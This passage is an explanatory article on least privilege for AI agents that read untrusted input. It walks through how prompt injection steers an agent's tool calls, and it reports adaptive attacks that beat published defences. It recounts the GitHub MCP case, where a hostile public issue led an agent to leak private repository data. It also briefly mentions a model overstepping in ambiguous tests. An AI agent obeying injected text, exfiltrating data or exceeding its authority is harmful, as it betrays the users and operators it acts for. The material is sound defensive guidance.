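# Least privilege for AI agents that read untrusted public data: working out the most each identity and tool can do

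## Why an agent's permissions set the limit on damage

Least privilege is the computer security principle that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. Engineers have used it since the 1970s to contain faulty programs and stolen accounts. It now also applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, to carry out a task. Many agents read text written by strangers, such as public issues, web pages and incoming email, and a stranger can word that text to steer what the agent does next. No training method or filter has yet stopped this every time. However, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) can limit the damage by deciding in advance how much the agent is able to do.

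### An agent that sorts public issues

Many software projects keep their code in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone with an account can file an issue, which is a post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. Suppose a project receives more issues than its maintainers can read, so it sets up an agent to sort them. Each new issue starts an automated workflow in which the agent reads the title and body, picks a label such as "bug" or "question", and posts a comment that thanks the author or asks for details.

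The agent's tools are the functions it can call. In this example, one reads an issue, one sets a label and one posts a comment. Every call reaches GitHub under an identity, which is the account, role, token or key whose permissions GitHub checks before carrying out the action. This is often a token, a long secret string that works like a password for programs. The issue's title and body are untrusted content, which means someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered them.

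SiliconANGLE (2026) describes workflows already in use on GitHub in which an agent reads incoming issues and acts on them without a person's prior approval. In the workflow that the security firm Noma attacked for its GitLost disclosure, the agent's identity could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, although it didn't need that access to sort issues.

### How prompt injection works

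A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow the instructions of whoever wrote that text.

1. An attacker files an issue. Most of it may look like an ordinary fault report, but one passage addresses the agent and asks for some other action.
2. The workflow starts, and the agent's software copies the issue into the model's input, next to the operator's instructions.
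3. The model generates a continuation of the whole input. If the passage has worked, the continuation contains a tool call of the attacker's choosing, with arguments of the attacker's choosing.
4. The agent's software sends the call to GitHub with the project's token. GitHub checks that the token permits the action and carries it out.
5. The result goes back into the model's input, where the attacker's instructions can put it to use in a further call.

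GitHub is working correctly here, since the token is valid. The problem arises when the issue's text is combined with the operator's instructions in one input. A database can receive a command and its values separately, and it never executes the values. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words, unrelated to the access tokens above), all of which influence its output through the same computation. Developers do mark which text comes from the operator and which from a tool, and they train models to give the operator precedence. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the precedence is a learned tendency that no software enforces. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in applications, which mix developers' instructions with third-party data "without a reliable mechanism to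 preserve the boundary" between them.

Better marking of untrusted text would not fully solve this problem, because the task requires the text to influence the agent. An issue that reads "this duplicates an earlier report, please close it" is both data and a request, and a maintainer may well want the agent to act on it. Whether a request is fair or hostile depends on what the operator would have wanted, which the agent cannot determine from the text's format.

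### Least privilege, the confused deputy and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among its design principles for secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer interactions between privileged programs to worry about. They used "principal" for what engineers now call an identity, and "domain" for the set of objects a principal could currently reach. Their term "confinement" meant letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it, which is close to what the operator of a sorting agent needs.

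For that agent, least privilege means an identity that can only read issues, set labels and post comments in one repository. This rules out giving the agent a maintainer's own token, which would work immediately but carry every permission the maintainer has collected.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about the damage such a shortcut can do. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) in a directory named SYSX. Its engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote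 the billing data.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. He considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. Checking file names fails because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users were allowed to write there. A system call for switching between the two authorities helped until some applications needed more than two. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

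The compiler's licence is a form of ambient authority, which is power a program has because of the identity it runs under, without presenting a permission for each object. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves the right to reach the object it names. The compiler gets a ticket for the debugging file from the user and one for the statistics file from the engineers. It has no ticket for the billing file, so it cannot misuse that file.

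An agent that runs on a maintainer's token recreates Hardy's situation, but the attacker controls more than the one file name that Tymshare's user did. A successful injection lets the attacker choose which tool runs, on what object, with what content and in what order. The request doesn't show whether the maintainer wanted the action or a stranger's issue prompted it, and GitHub logs it under the maintainer's name. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reports a case in which a public issue could make an agent with its user's GitHub access reveal private information. He calls this combination of permissions and exposure the lethal trifecta.

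Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as the fix for agents too, but they probably help an agent less than they helped the compiler. The compiler was fixed code, so its programmer could tie each write to the right capability. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use, so an injected instruction can misdirect any capability the agent holds. The attacker still can't use permissions the agent doesn't have.

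### Evidence for assuming that the attacker succeeds

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an operator can count on injections failing. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to coax forbidden output from a model). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, typically against a fixed set of known attack texts or generic optimisation with little compute.

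Nasr and colleagues tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. They repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, and revised the best ones. To do this they used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, and a genetic search in which a language model suggests the mutations. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They set no tight limit on computing power, because security engineers customarily assume an attacker who knows the design and has the resources to keep trying.

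| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds a safety prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Every case tested |
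| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

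The main finding is that adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for tool-using agents, fixed attacks had beaten Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. People did even better than the automated methods. On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One presented the attacker's action as a step required before the user's task, and another read like a company rule about record-keeping. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

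Each of these percentages comes from its own benchmark, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Detectors still have some value, because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attempts. None of the twelve defences tested limits what the agent's identity may do or isolates untrusted text from the part of the system that acts.

### The case that models have become robust

Developers have since trained their models hard against injection, and their system cards (the safety documents published with each model) record large gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, reports an internal test in which GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, delivered instructions through third-party content. These attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray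 Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model's *System Card*, which Anthropic published on 24 July 2026, reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The card puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, but OpenAI's figure is 27.0%, so the two tests must differ in some way and ranking models across the cards would be unreliable. In browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

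For comparison, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface in February 2026 succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If robustness keeps improving at anything like this pace, an operator may reasonably ask why they should assume that an attacker will succeed, since narrow permissions mean fewer features and more staff time.

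The developers' test methods partly explain the results. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra as well as to test it. The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks came from contests in early 2026, before Astra's release, so they are the kind of fixed set that Nasr and colleagues warn against. The choice of attacker and setting can affect failure rates more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 0% over 200 attempts in one constrained coding environment, while the later Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of single coding attempts against an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, a figure VentureBeat takes from the model's card. The higher rate is more likely due to a harder test than to a weaker model.

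### How many attacks to expect

A failure rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. Two studies suggest that a random public web page almost never contains an injection. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000. Site owners had placed about 81% of the injections on their own pages, often to deter AI crawlers. Only 220 came from users' comments and posts, the channel most like a public issue.

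The injections they found were also weak. Across 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A person checking the pages would have missed most of the injections, because about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

Google ran a similar sweep of Common Crawl. Its analysts matched known patterns, used Gemini to classify the intent of each candidate, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections that remained were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or text meant to keep agents away. Few were meant to steal data, and the analysts saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February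 2026. However, Google gives no absolute count, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. When Google's post appeared on 23 April 2026, Search Engine World warned site owners in *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* that reviews, comments and hidden text can all carry instructions to agents.

A low prevalence of attacks in public data reduces the risk to an agent that browses at random, but does little to reduce it for a project that someone has decided to attack. Filing an issue is free, and an attacker can file many. If the workflow's instructions are in the public repository, the attacker can also copy the whole setup and test attacks against the same model, so the operator sees only the attempt that works.

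### What failure rate would be low enough

Let p be the chance that one hostile attempt succeeds and N the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.2%, the best single-attempt figure above for a broad benchmark, that chance is 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. To keep it under a tolerated level t, p has to stay below about t/N. An operator who would accept a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and expects 10,000 hostile attempts in that time, needs p to be about one in a million, which is 2,000 times lower than 0.2%. With only 100 attempts, p can be about one in 10,000, which is still 20 times lower than 0.2%.

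The attempts are not independent. If they were, with a 17.8% chance of success each, an attack on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate reached only 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed easily in some scenarios and rarely in others. The formula therefore overstates the danger for some deployments and understates it for others, and an operator cannot easily tell which applies to theirs.

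Even if an agent resisted the attack in all 129 browser scenarios, and those were a random sample of the scenarios an attacker could construct, its failure rate across such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of no more than one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million attempts without a successful attack, and the attacker would have to adapt throughout to meet the standard set by Nasr and colleagues. A developer who could show that would give operators good grounds to drop the worst-case assumption. No published figure comes close to that rate, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

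An operator can also accept a much higher failure rate if a successful attack would do only trivial harm, such as putting the wrong label on an issue. But to know that the harm is trivial, someone must first work out the worst the agent can do.

### Maximum capability

Maximum capability is everything an identity, tool or chain could do if an attacker made every choice that is left to the agent. A chain is the set of agents, tools, identities and automated workflows in a deployment that can affect one another. For example, if the model chooses where a tool posts comments, the tool's maximum capability includes posting everywhere the identity can post. If ordinary software fixes the destination to the issue that started the run, the tool's maximum capability includes posting only to that issue.

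An agent's intended use is usually much narrower than its maximum capability. The maintainers intend the sorting agent to read one issue, label it and reply. Suppose its token also lets it read every repository in the organisation and edit issues in all of them. It could then copy private code into a public comment, close every open issue and publish any text under the project's name. Telling the agent to "only label and reply" doesn't reduce this maximum capability, because that instruction is just text in the model's input, and injected text can lead the model to ignore it.

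A log of an agent's past runs can help find permissions it never needs, but it can't show that a permission is harmless. Suppose the agent only set labels and posted polite replies in several thousand runs. As far as anyone knows, nobody was attacking it during those runs, so the log doesn't show what it could do under attack. Nobody has watched the agent use the permissions that are missing from the log.

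The most an agent can do can also grow while its code stays the same. Hardy observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong the day the engineers added the licence. Permissions also limit the damage when an agent oversteps without any attacker. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.0% of OpenAI's deliberately ambiguous workplace tests, even though its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user first.

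## Working out the most an identity can do

An agent's maximum capability depends on which identities it can use, and there are often more of them than the operator remembers setting up.

### Finding the identities

Michael Scott, who runs security at the data firm Immuta, says that when he examines an agent, he first wants to know which identity it operates under and whether that identity belongs to the agent alone or relies on a user's permissions (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*).

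The job that runs the sorting agent has two tokens, though the maintainers would probably name only the one they gave the agent. The other is the GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates at the start of every job on GitHub Actions, its service for automated workflows, whether or not anyone plans to use it. This token's permissions are limited to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines.

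An agent that drives a person's browser needs no token. The browser holds a session for every site where the person is logged in, so the agent can act as that person on all of them, including sites unrelated to the task.

Many agents reach a service through a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent and forwards its calls. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A server may forward calls under the user's identity or its own service account, and a bug can make it use the wrong identity. GitHub's MCP server had such a bug when one running copy served several users with lockdown mode, an optional protection, switched on. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), the server used the first user's credentials to make lockdown mode's queries for every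 later user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 through 1.1.1 as affected and rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.0 out of 10).

Keys are also stored in files and environment variables (named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts). In the instructions for version 1.4.0 of its MCP server, GitHub (2026) advises users to keep their token in an environment variable or a .env file, and notes that some applications require it in a configuration file. An agent that can also run commands on that machine may be able to read the token and call GitHub directly, bypassing any restrictions in the tool server.

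Such keys seem to be common. Token Security, which sells identity protection for agents, found that 51% of the external actions it examined in agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials. It also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never run, although their credentials still worked. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* reports both figures without a sample size, and Token Security stands to gain if the problem looks large.

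A search for identities should therefore cover everything the agent's process can read, as well as the settings page where someone entered the agent's token. On a rented cloud machine, that includes the local address where programs can fetch the machine's own credentials.

### The calculation for one identity

Effective permissions are what an identity may do once all grants, limits and denials that apply to it are combined. A simple formula for them is:

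E = ((G ∪ R) ∩ L) \ D

G is the set of actions that administrators have granted to the identity itself. R is the set of actions that the resources' own settings grant to it, for example when the owner of a storage folder adds the identity to its list of readers. The symbol ∪ combines the two sets. L is the set of actions that every boundary and token scope permits, and ∩ keeps only the actions that are also in L. D is the set of explicitly denied actions, which the formula removes last.

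Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, explains how it evaluates permissions in *Policy evaluation logic*. Within one account, AWS combines grants to the identity with grants on the resource, a permissions boundary limits the identity's grants, and an explicit denial overrides any grant. AWS also refuses anything that no policy allows, which it calls an implicit deny.

The rules depart from the simple formula in several cases.

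| Case | Simple formula | AWS's rule | Error in the formula's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource grants access directly to a user or to a role's current session | The boundary cuts the grant down | The grant stands even if the boundary omits the action | Too low |
| The identity and the resource belong to different accounts | One grant is enough | Both sides must allow the action | Too high |
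| The identity wants to assume a role or use a managed encryption key | One grant is enough | The role's or key's own policy must allow it | Too high |
| The identity is the account's root user | No access without a grant | Full access by default | Too low |

A limit that is too low is dangerous because the operator then approves an agent that can do more than the calculation shows, whereas one that is too high only makes the operator somewhat more cautious than necessary.

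AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example of a user who can do more than his permissions boundary allows. (IAM, for Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) The user, Nikhil, has a boundary that allows four services and explicitly denies access to a storage bucket for logs. That denial stops him from writing to the bucket even if someone edits the bucket's policy to let him. But the boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys, so he can read a secret if someone edits that secret's policy to let him. Operators should therefore explicitly deny an agent access to any resource they want to keep it away from, since leaving the resource out of the boundary may not be enough.

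The exception is narrower for roles, which are identities that a person or program takes on for a while. AWS (2025) applies the boundary when a resource grant names the role, but not when it names the temporary session in which someone is using the role. For a user or session that a resource names directly, the corrected formula is:

E = (((G ∩ B) ∪ R) ∩ O) \ D

B now contains only what the permissions boundary and the session's own policy allow, and it no longer restricts R. O contains what the organisation-wide policies allow, and it still restricts everything. AWS marks the page with this rule as a draft for its European cloud, but the documentation for its Chinese regions has the same rule.

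When a request crosses accounts, the identity's policy and the resource's policy must both allow it. In AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, a developer named Carlos has a role whose policy allows every action on the files in another account's bucket. The bucket's policy lets the role read and write files but doesn't mention deletion, so Carlos can create and edit files but can't delete them.

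Grants may also have conditions, such as a network address, a time of day or a tag on the resource. An attacker who controls the agent can often wait for the right time or choose a resource with the right tag. Counting a conditional grant in full is therefore safest for a worst-case limit, unless the attacker clearly can't meet the condition.

### Adding the identities it can become

The formula gives the permissions of one identity at one moment. Some permissions let an identity take control of another, so the calculation has to include the other identity's permissions too.

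1. Start with every identity the search found, and pool their effective permissions.
2. Look in the pool for any permission that gives control of a further identity. It may allow the holder to assume a role, mint a token (have a service issue a new one), reset a password, or read a file that contains a key.
3. Work out the effective permissions of each new identity and add them to the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

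With a fixed list of n identities, this takes at most n rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one identity. Step 2 has to examine the whole pool together, since one identity may be able to read an encrypted key file that only another can decrypt. A permission to edit permissions counts as every permission its holder could grant with it.

An example in AWS's documentation on boundaries shows why the second round matters. An administrator, María, wants a colleague, Zhang, to create user accounts for her. Zhang's boundary allows no actions on S3, AWS's file storage, so in the first round he has account management and a few monitoring functions. But he may create users if he attaches a particular boundary to each, and that boundary allows access to S3 except for the log bucket. He may also create access keys for these users, so the second round adds nearly all of S3. AWS notes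 that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3".

The same policy lets Zhang reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María. If the account had a second administrator whom the policy didn't name, Zhang could probably log in as that person, and a boundary on new users wouldn't prevent it. Zhang has no S3 permissions, so a review of those alone would miss this.

On GitHub, one token can similarly lead to another. A token with the "workflow" scope can add and change workflow files, and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* notes that these files can expose a GITHUB_TOKEN with different scopes. It gives the same warning about the "codespace" scope, which is for creating online development machines. A token without the "workflow" scope can still commit a workflow file if an identical file exists on another branch. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your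 Agent GitHub Access*, points out that an agent able to push code into a workflow can also reach the repository's stored secrets. Each secret may give access to another service, so working out the most an identity can do may mean checking services outside GitHub.

An identity can also act through a cloud service that has its own permissions. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* describes an example from an AWS conference session involving CloudTrail, the service that records activity in an account. CloudTrail uses the same service name in every customer's account, so a bucket that accepts files from that name without checking which trail sent them will also accept files from another customer's trail. CloudTrail is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

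### Why there is no general method

The loop above ends because it begins with a fixed list of identities. Zhang can create new users, so his list has no fixed length. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm solves the general form of this problem for every system.

They represented a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The system's rules are commands that check for certain rights and, if those are present, add or remove rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can ever put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

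The proof uses this table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman made each square of the tape a subject and used rights to represent the symbols, the order of the squares, and the machine's position and state. They wrote commands that imitate the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore decide whether any given program eventually halts, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

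The result still allows analysis of a particular system, but a method that always gives an answer must either restrict the rules or accept some imprecision. If commands can't create anything, for example, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle examine them all, although the number grows exponentially. An operator can also settle for an upper limit by representing all the users that Zhang could ever create as a single imaginary user who has everything their boundary allows. The loop then ends, and the answer is at worst too high.

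The take-grant model restricts the rules enough to make the question easy. It represents a system as a graph in which an arrow from one point to another shows the rights the first has over the second. Two rights, "take" and "grant", can spread other rights. If A has "take" over B, A can acquire any right that B has. If A has "grant" over B, A can pass any of its own rights to B. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights. Assuming a role or reading a credential works much like "take", and attaching a policy to someone else's account works much like "grant".

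Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder proved in 1977 that the safety question for this model can be answered in time proportional to the size of the graph. If every point is a subject, A can obtain a right over a file exactly when A already has it, or when a path of "take" and "grant" arrows, pointing in any direction, connects A to a subject that does. For example, suppose B has "take" over A, and B holds a right that A lacks. A creates a new object over which it has both "take" and "grant". B takes the "grant" right over that object from A and uses it to grant the object the right A lacks. A then takes that right from the object.

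This works only if B cooperates. A maintainer acting in good faith would not, but another agent that reads the same hostile issue might. The theorem therefore gives a sound upper limit when an attacker might control every identity on the path, but it overstates the danger when some of those identities belong to careful people. The model can also only approximate AWS and GitHub, because it lacks their denials and conditions.

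### Tools that check policies by proof

Even for a single identity, nobody can test every request, because policies contain wildcards that match an unlimited number of file names. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can analyze all possible requests at once. John Backes, Pauline Bolignano, Byron Cook and colleagues described the engine it uses in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018).

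The engine translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The variables are the parts of a request, such as who makes it, the action, the resource, and circumstances like the network address. To find out whether an agent's identity can ever delete a file from a certain bucket, the engine adds three conditions: the requester is the agent, the action is deletion, and the file is in that bucket. It then runs a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds some, they describe a request that the policy would allow. If it proves that none exist, the policy allows no such request, even one that testers would not have thought to try.

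The same method can compare two versions of a policy. The engine searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one doesn't, so a reviewer can confirm that an edit grants no new access.

Such a proof covers only the policies that go into the formula. A check on one policy document doesn't cover grants made on the resource side, which is how Nikhil got access to the secret. AWS has since added an analysis that combines several types of policy to show which identities in an organisation can reach a chosen resource. But a file in a bucket may contain a GitHub token, and a proof about AWS policies won't cover what that token can do. The operator has to add such links by hand and run the loop again.

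### Three GitHub credentials compared

Suppose the maintainer who sets up the sorting agent belongs to two organisations and can write to all 60 of their repositories, 45 of which are private. The agent needs to read, label and answer issues in one public repository. The maintainer could give it any of three credentials.

A classic personal token acts as its owner and has broad scopes. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* states that the token can access all of the owner's personal repositories and every organisation repository that the owner can access. A fine-grained personal token also acts as its owner, but only within one organisation or account, on selected repositories and with selected permissions. A GitHub App is an account for software, which an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The App obtains installation tokens. GitHub explains that these expire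 after one hour and can cover fewer repositories and permissions than the App has.

| | Classic token with the "repo" scope | Fine-grained token, one repository, issues only | App token, one repository, issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | All 60 repositories, the maintainer's personal ones, and everything public | Issues in the one repository, and all public repositories | Issues in the one repository, and public repositories |
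| Can write | Code, issues, collaborators and webhooks in all of these repositories, within the maintainer's own rights | Issues, labels and comments in the one repository | Issues, labels and comments in the one repository, and possibly new issues in other public ones |
| Can publish | Private code in any public repository it can write to, or in a new one | Whatever it can read, as issues or comments in the one repository | The same, possibly also as issues in other public repositories |
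| Expires | On a date the owner may choose to set, or after a year without use | On a date the owner chooses, or never | After one hour |

The last two credentials differ only slightly from each other, but both are far more limited than the classic token. With either of them, an attacker who steers the agent finds no private code to publish, whereas the classic token lets the attacker read 45 private repositories and copy them to many public places. Webhooks add another outlet (a route by which data can leave the operator's control) because they send a notice to a chosen web address whenever something happens in a repository. The one-hour limit helps if a token is stolen, but an injected agent can do its damage within seconds.

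The "possibly" in the table comes from an experiment by Haulos, who develops Airut, a system for giving Claude coding tasks by email or Slack. He had Claude attack Airut's defences every night. In one run, Claude held an App token for two repositories but opened an issue in a third, which was public. Haulos concluded that GitHub lets any authenticated account, including an App, open issues in any public repository. His test supports this only in part, because the third repository belonged to the same organisation and the App was installed across all of it. An operator can settle this by trying the same thing on a public repository outside the organisation. GitHub says fine-grained tokens can't yet contribute to public repositories where the token's owner isn't a member, but that should be tested too.

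The page where an administrator selects permissions doesn't show the rights that every logged-in account has. For GitHub, the formula therefore needs one more term, a baseline of public actions that is added after the scopes have narrowed the other rights. A token with access to private code and no visible permission to publish might still be able to make that code public through a baseline action.

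An App also has a private key that it uses to request tokens. If a request doesn't list repositories and permissions, the token covers everything the App was given. An agent that can read the key can therefore get a token with all of the App's access, so the key should be kept on a different machine. For a workflow that only concerns its own repository, GitHub suggests considering the automatic GITHUB_TOKEN. This is an App token limited to that repository, and the operator doesn't have to store a key for it.

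### The GitHub MCP disclosure of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs published the attack behind the case Willison discussed. Their test user had a public repository with a small Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal projects. The user had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub's MCP server, which gave the agent access to the whole account.

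The researchers filed an issue containing instructions in the public repository and then, as the user, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, fetched data from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but the researchers observed that many users allow all calls and stop checking.

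The agent could reach the private data without any software being broken, because the server worked on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Working out the most that account could do would have shown the danger before any attack, since a single identity could read private repositories and write to a public one. With a fine-grained token limited to the Pac-Man repository, the agent could not have fetched any private data, although the injected instructions could still have led it to vandalise the game.

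Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but found fixed token permissions too rigid for many uses. It proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that stops an agent from accessing a second repository in the same session. The firm sold a product that enforces such rules, but its objection to tokens has some merit, because a developer who works on 20 repositories would need either 20 tokens or one that covers both public and private code.

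GitHub has since added several protections to the server. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through the hosted version of the server and blocking calls that contain an exposed password or key, though the user can override a block. The scan would probably have let the leaked data through, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a password or key.

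In December 2025, GitHub (2025) changed the server to remove invisible characters and hidden passages from issues and pull requests by default, but it does not remove visible instructions. Users can also enable individual tools, so someone who needs two functions no longer has to load all 27 in the groups those functions belong to. This limits what the agent can do through the server but does not change the token's permissions.

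The third change was lockdown mode, which withholds text in public repositories written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code). It would have kept the hostile issue from the agent in the Invariant Labs test. But users have to switch it on, and it can't help an agent whose job is to read strangers' issues. GitHub's documentation for agent workflows lists issue triage as one of the cases for turning lockdown mode off.

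None of these changes reduces what the identity itself can reach. The user still decides that, though some organisations have decided it for their staff. In its guidance *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, the UK's environment department, Defra, requires fine-grained tokens for locally run copies of the server, so that each token covers specific repositories. GitHub's instructions of June 2026 also advise granting only the necessary permissions, but the first entry in their list of minimum scopes is still "repo". A user who follows that list with a classic token gives the agent access to both public and private repositories, as the test user did in May 2025.

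## Working out the most a tool can do

A token limits what a tool can do on the service that checks the token. The tool's code may set a tighter limit, for example by posting only to one issue. But code can also do things that need no token, such as sending a request to a web address. The most a tool can do therefore depends on both its code and its identity, and its name and description are poor evidence of either.

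*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions of tools on public MCP servers with the code behind them. One developer described a tool as a way to run SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries. (SQL is the language that most databases use for reading and changing data.) The code runs any SQL it receives, without checks, and makes the changes permanent. Another tool supposedly converts PDF files on the user's machine, but its code uploads them to an outside service. A third is meant to repeat a message, but it also adds a secret key from the server's environment to the reply.

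The model chooses tools by their names, descriptions and argument lists, without seeing the code. A person who approves tools from the same information has no more information than the model. Developers' labels for parts of an agent can be just as misleading. *CURA* (2026) inventories an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent's first stage is nominally a read-only check, but the source code gives it eight screen-navigation tools that act on the live machine immediately.

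### What sets the limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's request as a tool invocation if it makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Reading belongs on the list because it too can do damage, as the web fetcher below shows.

The maximum capability M of a tool can be written as:

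M = (⋃ F(a) for every a in A) ∩ (E ∪ N)

A is the set of arguments the tool's software accepts, and F(a) is the set of effects the code attempts when given the argument a. The symbol ⋃ combines the sets F(a) for every a in A. E contains the effective permissions of every identity the tool can use, and N contains the effects that need no credential, such as requesting a public web page or filling a disk.

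An operator can reduce M by having software set an argument, such as the destination of a comment, or by reducing the identity's permissions. For example, a tool that accepts any SQL statement can't delete anything if its database account is read-only. Rewording the tool's description doesn't change M.

Some calls also change what later calls can do. If one call writes a file and the next runs it, their combined effects belong in M, even though neither call could produce them alone.

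Working out F exactly isn't always possible, because deciding whether a program ever performs a given effect is at least as hard as Turing's halting problem, like the safety question in the previous section. A reviewer who can't follow the code, or doesn't have it, can instead assume that the tool does everything its process is able to do. That limit is often far too high, but it is safe because it doesn't underestimate what the tool can do.

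### The procedure

1. List the effects. Look in the code, including the libraries and helper programs it uses, for anything that reads, writes, sends, spends, deletes or executes. Many tools have more than one effect.
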